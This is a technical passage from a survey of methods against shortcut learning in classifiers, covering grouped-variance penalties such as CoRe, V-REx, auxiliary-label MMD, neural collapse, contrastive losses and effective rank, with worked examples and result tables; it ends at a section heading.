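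In the causal graph behind the method, the label causes the image. A hidden domain, such as the place where someone took the picture, influences the label. The label and the identity fully determine the core feature. The shortcut also depends on the label and identity, but it includes random variation and an external shift Δ that can differ between domains. The core feature and the shortcut produce the image. So the shortcut can correlate strongly with the label in training, but two images in the same group always have the same core feature and differ only in the shortcut.

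### Why the grouping matters

The within-class variance of an output splits into two parts:

E[Var(f | Y)] = E[Var(f | Y, ID)] + E[Var(E[f | Y, ID] | Y)].

CoRe penalises only variation among images of the same object. A penalty that groups images by label alone also penalises variation among different objects of the same class, so it discourages a classifier from responding to real differences between one waterbird and another.

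In the worked example, suppose that the core noise, v = 0.5, comes entirely from differences between birds, so c is the same in every picture of one bird. The background still matches the label in 95% of pictures, independently from picture to picture. If each group contains the pictures of one bird, the output's variance within a group is 0.19b², where b is the weight on the shortcut. A strong penalty on this variance drives b to zero without shrinking the core weight, a, so minority accuracy rises from 65% to 92%. If the groups are whole classes, the penalised variance is 0.5a² + 0.19b², and minority accuracy falls to 3%.

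Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen made the same comparison on CelebA, in a task where glasses were a shortcut for gender. Penalising either the variance within each label or the total variance didn't help when the relation between glasses and gender reversed. In two other CelebA tasks, CoRe lost most of its advantage over ordinary training when they grouped images of different people with the same label.

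### Two robustness theorems

The first theorem covers logistic regression on images in which a shortcut with q dimensions has a linear effect: x = x_core + W·s. It assumes that:

- within every group, the shortcut takes a continuous range of values around zero;
- W has full rank, so every dimension of the shortcut changes the image;
- the number of images minus the number of groups is at least q, with a probability that tends to 1 as the data grow.

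Under arbitrarily large shifts in the shortcut, ordinary training then has infinite loss, while CoRe with an infinite penalty approaches the lowest worst-case loss that any weights can achieve. In the proof, the penalty is zero only if the output is the same for any two images in a group. Their difference x − x′ consists only of shortcut variation, so the weights must be orthogonal to it. With enough such differences, the weights are orthogonal to every direction in which the shortcut can move the image.

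The infinite loss of ordinary training is less dramatic than it sounds. The theorem allows shifts of any size, so any non-zero weight on the shortcut makes the loss infinite.

The second theorem covers small shifts and more general models, provided the loss changes smoothly with the shift. To first order,

worst-case loss ≈ average loss + √ξ · E[SD(loss | Y, ID)]

where SD is the standard deviation and ξ limits the average squared size of the shift. The penalty strength λ = √ξ therefore corresponds to a particular range of shifts. The theorem measures them in units of the shortcut's own standard deviation inside a group, so λ = 0.5 protects against shifts of about half a standard deviation. If the shortcut never varies inside a group, that unit is zero and the theorem offers no protection at all.

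### Experiments with a reversed shortcut

In the main experiment, the task is to detect glasses in CelebA faces. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compressed the training images that show glasses, which lowered their quality barely visibly. In the reversed test set, they compressed the faces without glasses instead. The table includes three more of their experiments. Each pair of figures gives the error first on data like the training data, then on data where the shortcut's relation to the label has changed.

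| Task | Shortcut | Grouped images / all training images | Error without CoRe | Error with CoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or none | Image quality | 5,000 / 20,000 | 2%, 65% | 13%, 28% |
| Man or woman | Glasses | 500 / 16,982 | 2%, 39% | 6%, 24% |
| Adult or child (stick figures) | Movement | 50 / 20,000 | 3%, 41% | 4%, 9% |
| Horse or elephant | Colour | 250 / 1,850 | 24%, 52% | 30%, 30% |

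The penalty reduced the error on changed data every time and increased it on data like the training data, because the penalised model no longer used a cue that helps there. A few groups can be enough, since 50 pairs of stick figures gave results about as good as 2,000 did, though results with 20 pairs varied widely between runs. The error also depends on which images have identifiers. In the gender task, it was 24% on the reversed test set when half the grouped images showed men and 36% when all of them did.

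In the image-quality experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen first grouped different photographs of the same person, then replaced these groups with pairs made from a single photograph at two compression levels. The error on the reversed test set fell from 28% to 13%. Photographs of one person also differ in pose and lighting, so the penalty on the original groups probably suppressed some useful features along with image quality. The benefit of the new pairs came from identifying which images belonged together. Adding the recompressed copies to ordinary training made almost no difference, since the copies with glasses were also of low quality and the correlation remained.

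### When the shortcut never changes inside a group

The causal graph assumes that the core feature is exactly the same in every image of an object. A network's measurement of it is not, because a bird may turn its head or stand half in shadow. Let u be the part of the core noise that changes from one picture of a bird to the next, and let w be the average variance of the shortcut inside a group. The penalised variance is then a²u + b²w, and under a strong penalty the weight on the shortcut relative to the core feature becomes

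r = 0.9u/w.

In the table, the total core noise stays at v = 0.5, and a tenth of it varies between pictures of the same bird, so u = 0.05. The loss is still computed on the ordinary training data, and only the penalty's groups change.

| Backgrounds inside a group | w | r | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 0.74 | 65% |
| Every bird equally often on both | 1 | 0.05 | 91% |
| Each picture matches the label with probability 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 86% |
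| 2% of birds equally often on both, the rest always on one | 0.02 | 2.25 | 4% |
| Every bird always on one | 0 | Shortcut only | 0% |

The penalty helps when w is above about 0.06 and amplifies the shortcut when w is below it. In general, it amplifies the shortcut when w is less than 0.61u/v. If the shortcut never varies inside a group, using it incurs no penalty, while any use of the core feature is penalised for measurement noise. According to Park and colleagues' formula, both effects raise worst-group error.

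Groups in which the object varies but the background doesn't are easy to create by accident. A camera trap, for example, may take ten frames of the same animal moving against the same scenery. Penalising variation among those frames would teach a classifier to ignore the animal's posture and visible shape, and would not discourage it from using the background.

### Consistency between augmented copies

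If no images have identifiers, researchers can group each image with altered copies of itself and penalise differences between their outputs or representations. The alteration then determines which features the penalty suppresses. For rotated digits, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen found that such a penalty needed fewer rotated copies than ordinary augmentation to reach the same error. But penalising differences between rotated copies does not suppress background features, and common alterations such as cropping and colour changes usually leave the same scenery in both copies, so w for the background is close to zero.

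*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) sorts augmentations by what they randomise. Generic ones randomise noise that is unrelated to both the label and the data source. Domain-invariant ones randomise everything that depends on the source, including information that would still be useful elsewhere. Targeted ones randomise only the shortcut. In wildlife photos, for example, they would randomise the particular rocks and trees around a camera but keep the kind of habitat, which can be real evidence about the species.

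Generic augmentation can help on average and still hurt where shortcuts matter. *Corner Cases* (2025) compares a standard image network trained without augmentation to one trained with a combination of popular methods that erase or blend parts of images. Augmentation raised accuracy in three of the benchmark's four groups of test images and lowered it in the fourth, for objects of every size. The experiment had no consistency penalty, so it shows only that these alterations do not reliably break the shortcut.

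Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut out the bird in each Waterbirds image and use an image generator to fill in four new backgrounds, two with water and two with land. Copies of one bird on different backgrounds form pairs, and a contrastive loss makes the representations within each pair similar and pushes those of different original images apart. The bird's pixels hardly change between copies, so in the terms of the worked example u is small and w is large.

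After this stage, they fine-tuned the network with group labels, giving the most weight to the group with the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM. Pairing accounted for only about three points of that gap, since the same fine-tuning on the generated images without the pairing stage reached 89.6%. Training on the original images with group labels alone reached 91.6%. A harder test uses photographs of foxes and wolves in autumn scenes and dim light, which appeared in neither the training images nor the generated ones. Worst-group accuracy on this test was 87.4%, compared with 74.9% for ERM, but an existing method that only retrains the last layer on balanced data reached 87.3%.

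For text, a language model can make the copies. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) considers predicting a person's occupation from a biography, with gender as the shortcut. The language model changes names and pronouns but does not change the description of the job. The method works at prediction time, without retraining, but the user has to know the shortcut and all its possible values.

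Augmentation can also remove the core feature. According to *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025), models that learn by matching augmented copies pick up only features that vary more across the data than under the augmentation. Stretching and bending microscope images can therefore hide small differences in cell shape that matter for the task. However, the augmentation need not align perfectly with the irrelevant features. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) finds that when irrelevant features are strong, methods that match representations are less sensitive to this alignment than methods that reconstruct the image.

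*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) tries to choose the alteration automatically. It learns a representation whose dimensions correspond to separate features, then alters the dimensions most correlated with the label and trains the classifier to keep its outputs consistent. The method assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than core features do. That is true of Colored MNIST but not of Waterbirds, where the method would suppress the core feature if the representation captured the bird well.

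### Equalising the loss across environments

V-REx, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduces, needs no information about individual objects. It needs several training environments and minimises

Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, R_m)

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The penalty sees one number per environment. It does not restrict how widely the outputs or hidden values spread, so it gives a network no reason to compress its representation.

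On data like Colored MNIST, a short calculation shows what the penalty measures. Suppose that environments differ only in the proportion pₑ of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Then

Rₑ = pₑ · L_majority + (1 − pₑ) · L_minority

and with two environments the variance is

((p₁ − p₂)/2)² · (L_minority − L_majority)².

V-REx thus penalises the gap in loss between the minority and majority groups, without knowing which examples belong to which group. In the worked example, the minority group has the higher logistic loss whenever the shortcut's weight is positive. A strong enough penalty therefore removes the shortcut no matter how noisy the core feature is, as long as the noise is the same in every environment. CoRe and the within-class penalty do not guarantee this.

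Equalising losses across environments can require a worse fit to the training data. On Colored MNIST, with the error rate as the loss, the colour rule's loss has a variance of 0.0025 across the two training environments and the digit rule's has none, but the colour rule's total error is 0.2 lower. The digit rule therefore has the lower V-REx objective only if the penalty weight β exceeds 80. If the colour rule's errors were 16% and 14% instead of 20% and 10%, β would have to exceed 2,000.

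V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 66.9% for IRM, but researchers had tuned the settings on the test environment. On DomainBed, which used only training environments to choose settings, V-REx scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 52.0%. V-REx was also within a point of ERM on three other datasets. The first result shows that the penalty can remove the shortcut, and the second shows that the right strength is hard to find without test data.

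V-REx and IRM have different weaknesses. V-REx did better than IRM on versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits, colours or classes also differed between environments. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024) gives an example without environment-specific noise where V-REx finds the invariant predictor, but the practical version of IRM selects one that can do worse than ERM.

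V-REx can amplify the shortcut when one environment is inherently harder than another. Suppose the digit rule misclassifies 30% of images in one environment and 20% in the other, while the colour rule misclassifies 28% in both. If ERM had to choose one of the two, it would choose the digit rule, which is more accurate overall. V-REx switches to the colour rule once β exceeds 24, because the digit rule's losses differ between environments. The 2020 paper reports that V-REx performed poorly on synthetic tasks of this kind and that IRM did better.

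### A shortcut that is equally reliable everywhere

If p₁ = p₂ and nothing else differs between the environments, every classifier has the same expected loss in both, so the penalty is zero and V-REx becomes ERM. It does no harm, unlike CoRe in the corresponding case, but it gives no protection either. If p₁ and p₂ differ only slightly, the penalty is weak because it depends on the square of p₁ − p₂. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that IRM's penalty can also stay small when the training environments are very similar, even though the model uses the shortcut.

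In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study a linear model in which the label generates the shortcut with a strength that can vary between environments. They prove that if the strength is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the core features. When the strengths differ, the number of examples needed per environment is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, under conditions that include enough variation in every shortcut direction. Two environments with very different shortcut strengths can therefore be more useful than ten with nearly equal strengths. Their general guarantee for this model requires at least one more environment than there are shortcut dimensions.

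In their synthetic tests, raising the measure of difference between environments from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. Their image results are harder to interpret. On Colored MNIST, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% when the environments did not differ to 84% when they differed strongly, but ERM's also rose, from 54% to 76%. IRM's seven-point lead when the environments did not differ must have come from something other than comparing them. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the "high diversity" condition also removed the bias shared by all environments, which would help any method.

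### Penalties that use a label for the shortcut

Sometimes the training data include a label for the shortcut, such as the background of each photograph or the sex of each patient. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use this label, V, during training but do not need it at deployment. In their causal graph, the target label Y and the shortcut V are correlated and both affect the image, but neither causes the other. Their method needs some examples of every combination of Y and V.

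Penalising any dependence of the representation on the background would be a mistake, because the penalty would be almost as large for a perfect bird detector as for a pure background detector. In a balanced dataset where bird type and background agree in 95% of images, a bird detector that outputs 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds averages 0.9 on water and −0.9 on land. A background detector averages 1 and −1.

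Makar and colleagues therefore first weight each example by

P(Y)P(V) / P(Y, V).

The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the distribution of the representation at V = 0 with that at V = 1 and is zero only when the two are identical. In the balanced dataset, the weight is 0.53 for majority examples and 10 for minority examples. Bird and background are unrelated in the weighted data, so the bird detector averages zero on both backgrounds and only the background detector is penalised.

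This penalty is also a variance-reducing regulariser in the classical sense. With unlimited data, weighting the examples would be enough to remove the shortcut, but with limited data, a few heavily weighted examples make the model's fitted parameters noisy. For a linear model, Makar and colleagues show that the penalty limits the model's weight along the direction that separates the two backgrounds and does not restrict the other directions. The restriction adds no bias because the best shortcut-free classifier does not depend on V in the weighted data. The penalty still improved performance on a version of Waterbirds with no correlation between bird and background.

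They also tested the method on chest X-rays, with sex as a shortcut for pneumonia. The entries are AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

| Method | Shortcut uninformative in the test | Test like training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting and MMD penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Weighting and L2 penalty | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| MMD penalty, unweighted in training | 0.70 | 0.75 |
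| MMD penalty within each label | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| L2 penalty only | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| REx | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Adding the MMD penalty to weighting raised the score under the shift by 0.06 and barely lowered it without the shift. Comparing patients within each label is also consistent with the causal graph, but Makar and colleagues suspect that small training batches contain too few examples of each combination of label and shortcut to estimate that penalty well. They attribute REx's poor results to the lack of weighting. The comparison with ordinary training is less reliable because that training was probably unstable. A model free to use the shortcut should do well on data like its training data, but the ordinarily trained model scored 0.71 there, with a standard error of 0.06 over five runs.

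The auxiliary label works even when a shortcut is equally reliable everywhere, because the method needs only one environment. But someone has to know the shortcut in advance and record it, and a wrong guess may not help. In a baseline from the same paper, random flips and rotations did not make the Waterbirds classifier robust enough, because they leave the water behind the bird.

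## Pulling every example of a class to one point

Most datasets do not record which images show the same object or which environment an image came from, so a within-class penalty must treat all images with the same label as interchangeable. Networks also tend towards low within-class variance without any penalty if training continues long enough.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described this drift in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It appears when training continues well past the point at which the network classifies every training example correctly. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, list its four parts:

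- the representations of each class gather at their class mean;
- the class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart;
- the final classifier's weights line up with the class means;
- the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches −1/(K − 1). The means of two classes therefore sit at opposite points, and the means of three form an equilateral triangle. Geometers call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.

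The usual measure of the first part compares within-class with between-class variance:

NC1 = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class means, averaged over classes, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means. The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse when a matrix has none. Complete collapse gives NC1 = 0.

For a one-dimensional representation and two classes, NC1 is half the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance. In the worked example, a background detector has NC1 = ½ · 0.19/0.81 ≈ 0.12 and the core feature with noise v = 0.5 has NC1 = ½ · 0.5/1 = 0.25, so the background is the more collapsed feature by this measure. The Fisher discriminant is the combination of the two with the lowest NC1, about 0.08, but it classified only 3% of the minority group correctly.

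NC1 is the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, so a network cannot lower it by shrinking its hidden values, as it could with a plain variance penalty. But NC1 is uninformative when all classes merge into one point, because both variances are then zero.

How far networks collapse depends on the task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST in the early experiments, but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph dataset.

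### Losses that gather a class

Centre loss adds the squared distance between each example's representation and the centre of its class:

½ Σᵢ ‖h(xᵢ) − c(yᵢ)‖²

where h(xᵢ) is the representation and c(yᵢ) the centre for label yᵢ. This is the within-class variance times half the number of examples. It rewards tight classes but not separate ones, so the classification loss has to keep the centres apart. The coefficient is usually small. *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), which classifies radar images, uses 0.0005.

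Supervised contrastive loss works on pairs. It scales every representation z to unit length, takes one example i as the anchor, and computes

−(1/|P|) Σ_p ln [ exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

where p runs over the set P of other examples with the anchor's label, a runs over all other examples in the batch, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls when the anchor moves closer to its own class relative to everything else. Unlike centre loss, it rewards both tightness and separation.

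Both losses treat all pairs from one class alike, and most of those pairs share a background. If 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels stand on sand, with the rest on the other background, two random cows have the same background with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. A random cow and camel have different backgrounds with the same probability. A representation that encodes only the background therefore places 90.5% of same-class pairs together and 90.5% of different-class pairs apart. Its within-class variance comes only from the other 9.5% of same-class pairs, which have different backgrounds.

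### What a collapsed training set can hide

To move the minority examples, the remaining 5% of a class, to where the majority already is, the network can learn the core feature or memorise those examples one by one. NC1 on the training images is zero in both cases.

The table uses the worked example again. "New images" come from the same distribution as the training images.

| What the representation uses | NC1, training images | NC1, new images | Accuracy on new minority images |
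|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0% |
| Background, with the minority memorised | 0 | 0.12 | 0% |
| Core feature with v = 0.5, with its noise memorised | 0 | 0.25 | 92% |
| Noise-free core feature | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Measuring NC1 on new images exposes the memorisation, but it still ranks the background above the noisy core feature.

A network can also need less memorisation if it uses the shortcut. Suppose the penalty per example grows with the square of the correction, as in the earlier calculation for the max-margin classifier. A network that uses the background has to move 5% of the examples by a distance of 2, so its average penalty is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 per example. A network that uses the core feature has to correct the noise in every example, and its average penalty is v. Pressure to collapse therefore favours the shortcut once v exceeds 0.2. If the core feature has no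 noise and the network doesn't memorise, the pressure favours the core feature, as in Puli and colleagues' theorem on equal margins.

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) confirms by proof that collapse in training does not determine which features a network learns. The proof covers a linear network trained with a variant of supervised contrastive loss. Each input has a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), some irrelevant features and noise, and there are far more dimensions than examples. Every minimiser of the loss maps all training examples of a class to exactly one point. Yet some minimisers keep the subclass feature so clearly that a linear classifier can read it from new examples almost perfectly, while the minimiser with the smallest weights discards it completely. Minimisers that keep the feature exist because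 the network can use the noise in each training example to cancel the subclass feature on those examples alone.

Their data are balanced, so fluffiness is unrelated to the label. The result suggests that collapse with small weights would remove a background that is equally common in both classes. The same may not hold for a background that predicts the label, because small weights can then favour keeping it.

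### Collapse on data with a shortcut

Wang and colleagues compared collapse on CIFAR-10 with collapse on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where most images in each class have a type of corruption specific to that class and 5% of images, the minority group, break the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the measures of the first three parts of collapse all went to zero over 500 epochs. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy on the majority group rose quickly for about 60 epochs and the measures fell, as the network arranged its representation by type of corruption. After fitting the majority group, the network began to fit the minority examples. Their training loss also reached zero, but accuracy on the minority group stayed low and the collapse stalled.

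Wang and colleagues argue that the early, shortcut-based arrangement is hard to undo with so few minority examples. Training loss is low once each example is on the right side of the boundary by a good margin, so a network can memorise the minority group without moving its examples all the way to the class mean. In this experiment, incomplete collapse did accompany reliance on the shortcut.

NC1 would make a poor warning sign in general. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tracked it on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. After an initial drop it levelled off and did not approach zero, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Values on training and held-out data differed by less than a factor of ten. With two classes and at most ten random directions, the paper's estimation method has an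 error of 45% or more, but a fall of several orders of magnitude would still have been visible. The image feature vectors have 100,352 entries, which are apparently the values before the network averages over positions in the image. The vector that reaches the final classifier may therefore collapse further.

Hill and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer on held-out data improved worst-group accuracy when the held-out data had a better balance of groups than the training data, and otherwise generally did not. They had suspected that retraining helps because the training images collapse to class means dominated by the majority group, which biases the classifier, while held-out images do not collapse. Their measurements did not support this. On these benchmarks, collapse is therefore unlikely to be why ordinary training relies on the shortcut.

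### Supplying the shortcut in advance

Wang and colleagues' remedy, ETF-Debias, gives the network a ready-made shortcut to make it less likely to learn one itself. They create one fixed vector for each value of the shortcut, such as each type of corruption, and arrange these vectors in the symmetric pattern that collapse would produce. During training, the classifier receives the learned representation together with the vector for that image's shortcut value. An extra loss term encourages the classifier to rely on the fixed vector for shortcut information. At test time they replace the vector with zeros, so the prediction depends only on the learned representation.

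The fixed vector quickly makes the classifier confident on the majority group. The majority examples then contribute less gradient, so the minority examples have more influence on the representation. The table gives accuracy in percent on test sets without the correlation, when 5% of the training examples are in the minority group.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Best competing method | ETF-Debias |
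|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour | 74.2 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Type of corruption | 39.5 | 62.4 | 65.3 |
| Biased FFHQ (faces) | Gender | 78.9 | 87.4 | 94.0 |
| Dogs & Cats | Colour of the animal | 76.6 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| BAR (human actions) | Background | 79.3 | 82.0 | 83.7 |

Accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 rose from 17.1% to 40.1% when the minority group was 0.5%. The method needs a shortcut label for every training image. In three of the five rows (Colored MNIST, Biased FFHQ and BAR), the best competing method did not use these labels, so those margins partly reflect the extra information.

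The networks trained this way also collapsed more completely, but this may simply be a result of better features. A network that has learned the core feature can use it to bring both groups in a class together. Because the method never penalises within-class variance, the result does not show that collapse made the networks more accurate.

### Gathering only the pairs that cross the shortcut

A more direct approach is to gather the 9.5% of same-class pairs whose backgrounds differ. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, call the average distance between the representations in such pairs the alignment loss. On a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours, a stronger correlation between colour and class raised the alignment loss of ordinary training and lowered its worst-group accuracy. For each class, they also prove that, with probability 1 − δ,

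worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B·C₁·(alignment loss) + C₂ √(8 ln(G/δ)/n)

Here B bounds the size of the final weights, C₁ bounds how fast the loss can change, and C₂ bounds how large the loss can get. G is the number of groups in the class, and n is the number of training examples in the smallest of those groups.

The last term is large for small groups. For the 56 waterbirds on land, with G = 2 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.73·C₂, so the bound allows a gap of almost three quarters of the largest possible loss even with perfect alignment. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, it is 0.15·C₂. The term also does not account for memorisation. A network that has memorised its training examples can align them perfectly and still do badly on new minority images, so the bound is reliable only if the distances are measured on images outside the training set.

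Zhang and colleagues' method avoids the need for shortcut labels by first training an ordinary network and using its predictions as a stand-in for the shortcut. A second network then learns with a contrastive loss that pulls together examples of the same class with different predictions and pushes apart examples of different classes with the same prediction. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for the best earlier method without group labels. The average gain over four benchmarks was 3.6 points. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) forms its pairs similarly, from clusters in the first network's representation.

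In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of targeted and untargeted gathering. They generated images of coloured shapes with one or two holes, on a striped or dotted background that matched the label in 95% of training images. Their loss weights three kinds of same-class pair separately, using colour as the object's identity.

| Pairs with the most weight | Worst-group accuracy |
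|---|---|
| None (standard supervised contrastive loss) | 61.2% |
| None (equal weights for the three kinds) | 60.3% |
| Same colour, any background | 58.1% |
| Same colour, different background | 78.5% |
| Same colour, different background first, then same colour and background | 80.7% |

The first three results are within about two standard deviations of one another, so only the weight on pairs with different backgrounds made a clear difference. The experiment did not include a baseline trained without a contrastive loss, so it cannot show whether the standard loss amplified the shortcut or only failed to remove it. It also used the true background labels.

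On real chest X-rays, where medical devices were the shortcut, part of the benefit came from giving rare groups more weight. A plain classifier on frozen features had a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%. Adding the weighting raised this to 71.0%, and Nadir and colleagues' full contrastive method, which includes the same weighting, reached 73.0%. On Waterbirds, the plain classifier reached 58.1%, the weighted classifier 79.4%, and the contrastive method 87.1% without the weighting.

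Park and colleagues vary the strength of a related penalty on the difference between a class's mean representations on its different backgrounds. On a Colored MNIST with a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 71.6% at strengths 0 and 0.5, and 72.8% at strength 1. The gain is small partly because the rest of their objective already gives the most weight to the worst group.

These penalties all use shortcut labels or a substitute for them. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the strength of an untargeted within-class penalty, such as centre loss, and measured worst-group accuracy. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* comes closest. It penalises the spread of each class to help the harder classes, but it focuses on per-class accuracy. The prediction that such a penalty amplifies a shortcut when the core feature is noisy is therefore based on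 the worked example and related theory, and has not been tested directly on deep networks.

### Grokking and the information bottleneck

Some theory seems to point the other way, because it ties lower within-class variance to better generalisation. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, set out to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but its test accuracy jumps only much later. For two equally common classes placed symmetrically around the decision boundary, their first theorem reduces to

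test error ≤ 1/(1 + m²/V)

where m is the distance from the boundary to the class mean, on the correct side, and V is the within-class variance over the whole distribution. The less a class spreads around its mean, the fewer of its members can fall on the wrong side.

Two further results connect this to training. The variance on the training set approaches V at a rate of about 1/√n for a class with n examples, with a factor that grows with the network's complexity. And under gradient descent with squared loss, weight decay λ and step size η, the time needed to fit the data and the time needed to collapse scale as

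(1/η) ln(1/ε₁) and (1/(λη)) ln(1/ε₂)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the target levels. Apart from the logarithms and constants, a weight decay of 0.01 makes collapse take 100 times as long as fitting. The proof assumes a particular network shape, a smooth activation and a suitable starting point. In experiments on MNIST, test accuracy rose as the within-class variance fell, and stronger weight decay brought both changes forward.

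They also prove that within-class variance limits how much a representation retains about the input beyond the label:

I(Z; X | Y) ≤ V′/(2σ²)

V′ is the within-class variance after all representations are scaled so that the longest has length 1, and σ² is the variance of a little noise added to make the information finite. This would explain why some networks compress their representations late in training, which is a goal of the information bottleneck method.

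These theorems don't distinguish core features from shortcuts, because "test" means new data from the training distribution. In the worked example, the background (m = 0.9, V = 0.19) has an error bound of 0.19 and a true error of 5%, while the core feature (v = 0.5) has a bound of 0.33 and a true error of 8%. So the bound is correctly lower for the background on data like the training data. If the background is independent of the label at deployment, its m becomes 0 and its bound rises to 1, which guarantees nothing.

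The compression result has the same limitation, because a very reliable shortcut contains almost no information beyond the label for compression to remove. A background detector retains only 0.29 bits beyond the label when the background matches the label 95% of the time, and 0.08 bits at 99%.

The error bound holds for a single group if m and V come from that group's images. For the minority group, the background detector's mean is on the wrong side of the boundary, so the bound is correctly 1. But the guarantee that training variance reflects true variance then depends on the group's size. Only 56 of about 1,100 waterbirds are on land, so the 1/√n factor is about 4.5 times as large for that group as for the whole class.

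### What collapse is good for

Tight classes have advantages when no shortcut is involved. In a study of texture classification, *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) finds that networks with lower within-class variance tend to have higher test accuracy. It measures variance only in directions that affect the classifier, since spread in other directions does no harm. Collapse can also help detect unfamiliar inputs, because an input far from every known class stands out more when each class occupies a small region. *MahaVar* (2026) relies on this geometry and notes that the pattern starts to appear well before collapse is complete.

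Compactness also helps transfer to new classes. The radar study uses centre loss because compact classes leave more room in the representation for classes that arrive later. If the new classes are also compact, they need fewer labelled examples. For a class with variance V, the mean of k examples has variance V/k around the true class mean, so a class with a tenth of the variance needs a tenth of the examples for an equally precise estimate.

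That proviso can fail when the new classes are subdivisions of the old ones. A network that has mapped all dogs to one point cannot tell fluffy dogs from the rest. Xue and colleagues ran simulations in which the network had separated the subclasses by epoch 45 but later merged them. They prove that adding an unsupervised contrastive loss, which pulls together only altered copies of the same image, preserves the subclass feature in the solution with the smallest weights.

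The evidence on fairness between groups is mixed. Hill and colleagues cite one study in which collapsed language models were less biased and another in which collapse made the representations of different groups harder to separate.

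## Concentrating the representation in few directions

Neural collapse gathers each class around its own mean. A penalty can also change the shape of the whole representation, so that it varies widely in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. This differs from shrinking the total variance, and the two can have opposite effects on a shortcut.

### Singular values and effective rank

The representations of n examples form a matrix Z, with one row per example and one column per hidden value. The singular values of Z, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how far the rows spread along a set of perpendicular directions. If every column has mean zero, σᵢ²/n is the variance along direction i, and the total variance is the sum of these terms.

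Effective rank measures how evenly the spread is divided among the directions. Dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them gives shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is the entropy of these shares:

ρ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Some papers report e^ρ instead, which is easier to interpret because it equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero.

| Singular values | Sum of squares | Sum | ρ | e^ρ |
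|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 20 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 9.85, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 12.85 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |

Dividing every singular value by ten reduces the total variance by a factor of 100 but leaves the effective rank unchanged. Changing the singular values from 5, 5, 5, 5 to 10, 0, 0, 0 reduces the effective rank to zero without changing the total variance.

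### What disappears with a weak direction

The two-variable animal example shows why losing directions can hurt the minority group. Its core feature c and shortcut s are each ±1 and agree in 95% of examples. A representation that holds both has a variance of 1.9 along c + s and 0.1 along c − s, so its e^ρ is about 1.6. This value would be 2 if the features were unrelated and about 1.4 if they agreed in 99% of examples.

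If a network drops the weaker direction, only c + s remains. Cows on grass and camels on sand are as far apart as before, but cows on sand and camels on grass both have c + s = 0, so no classifier can tell them apart. Accuracy on the minority group therefore falls to chance, while accuracy on the majority group does not fall.

A representation that holds only c and one that holds only s both have an effective rank of zero, so low rank alone does not determine which feature survives. One way to control which one survives is to identify the shortcut's direction and then penalise reliance on it, as Park, Kim and colleagues do using shortcut labels.

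### Stronger shortcuts go with lower effective rank

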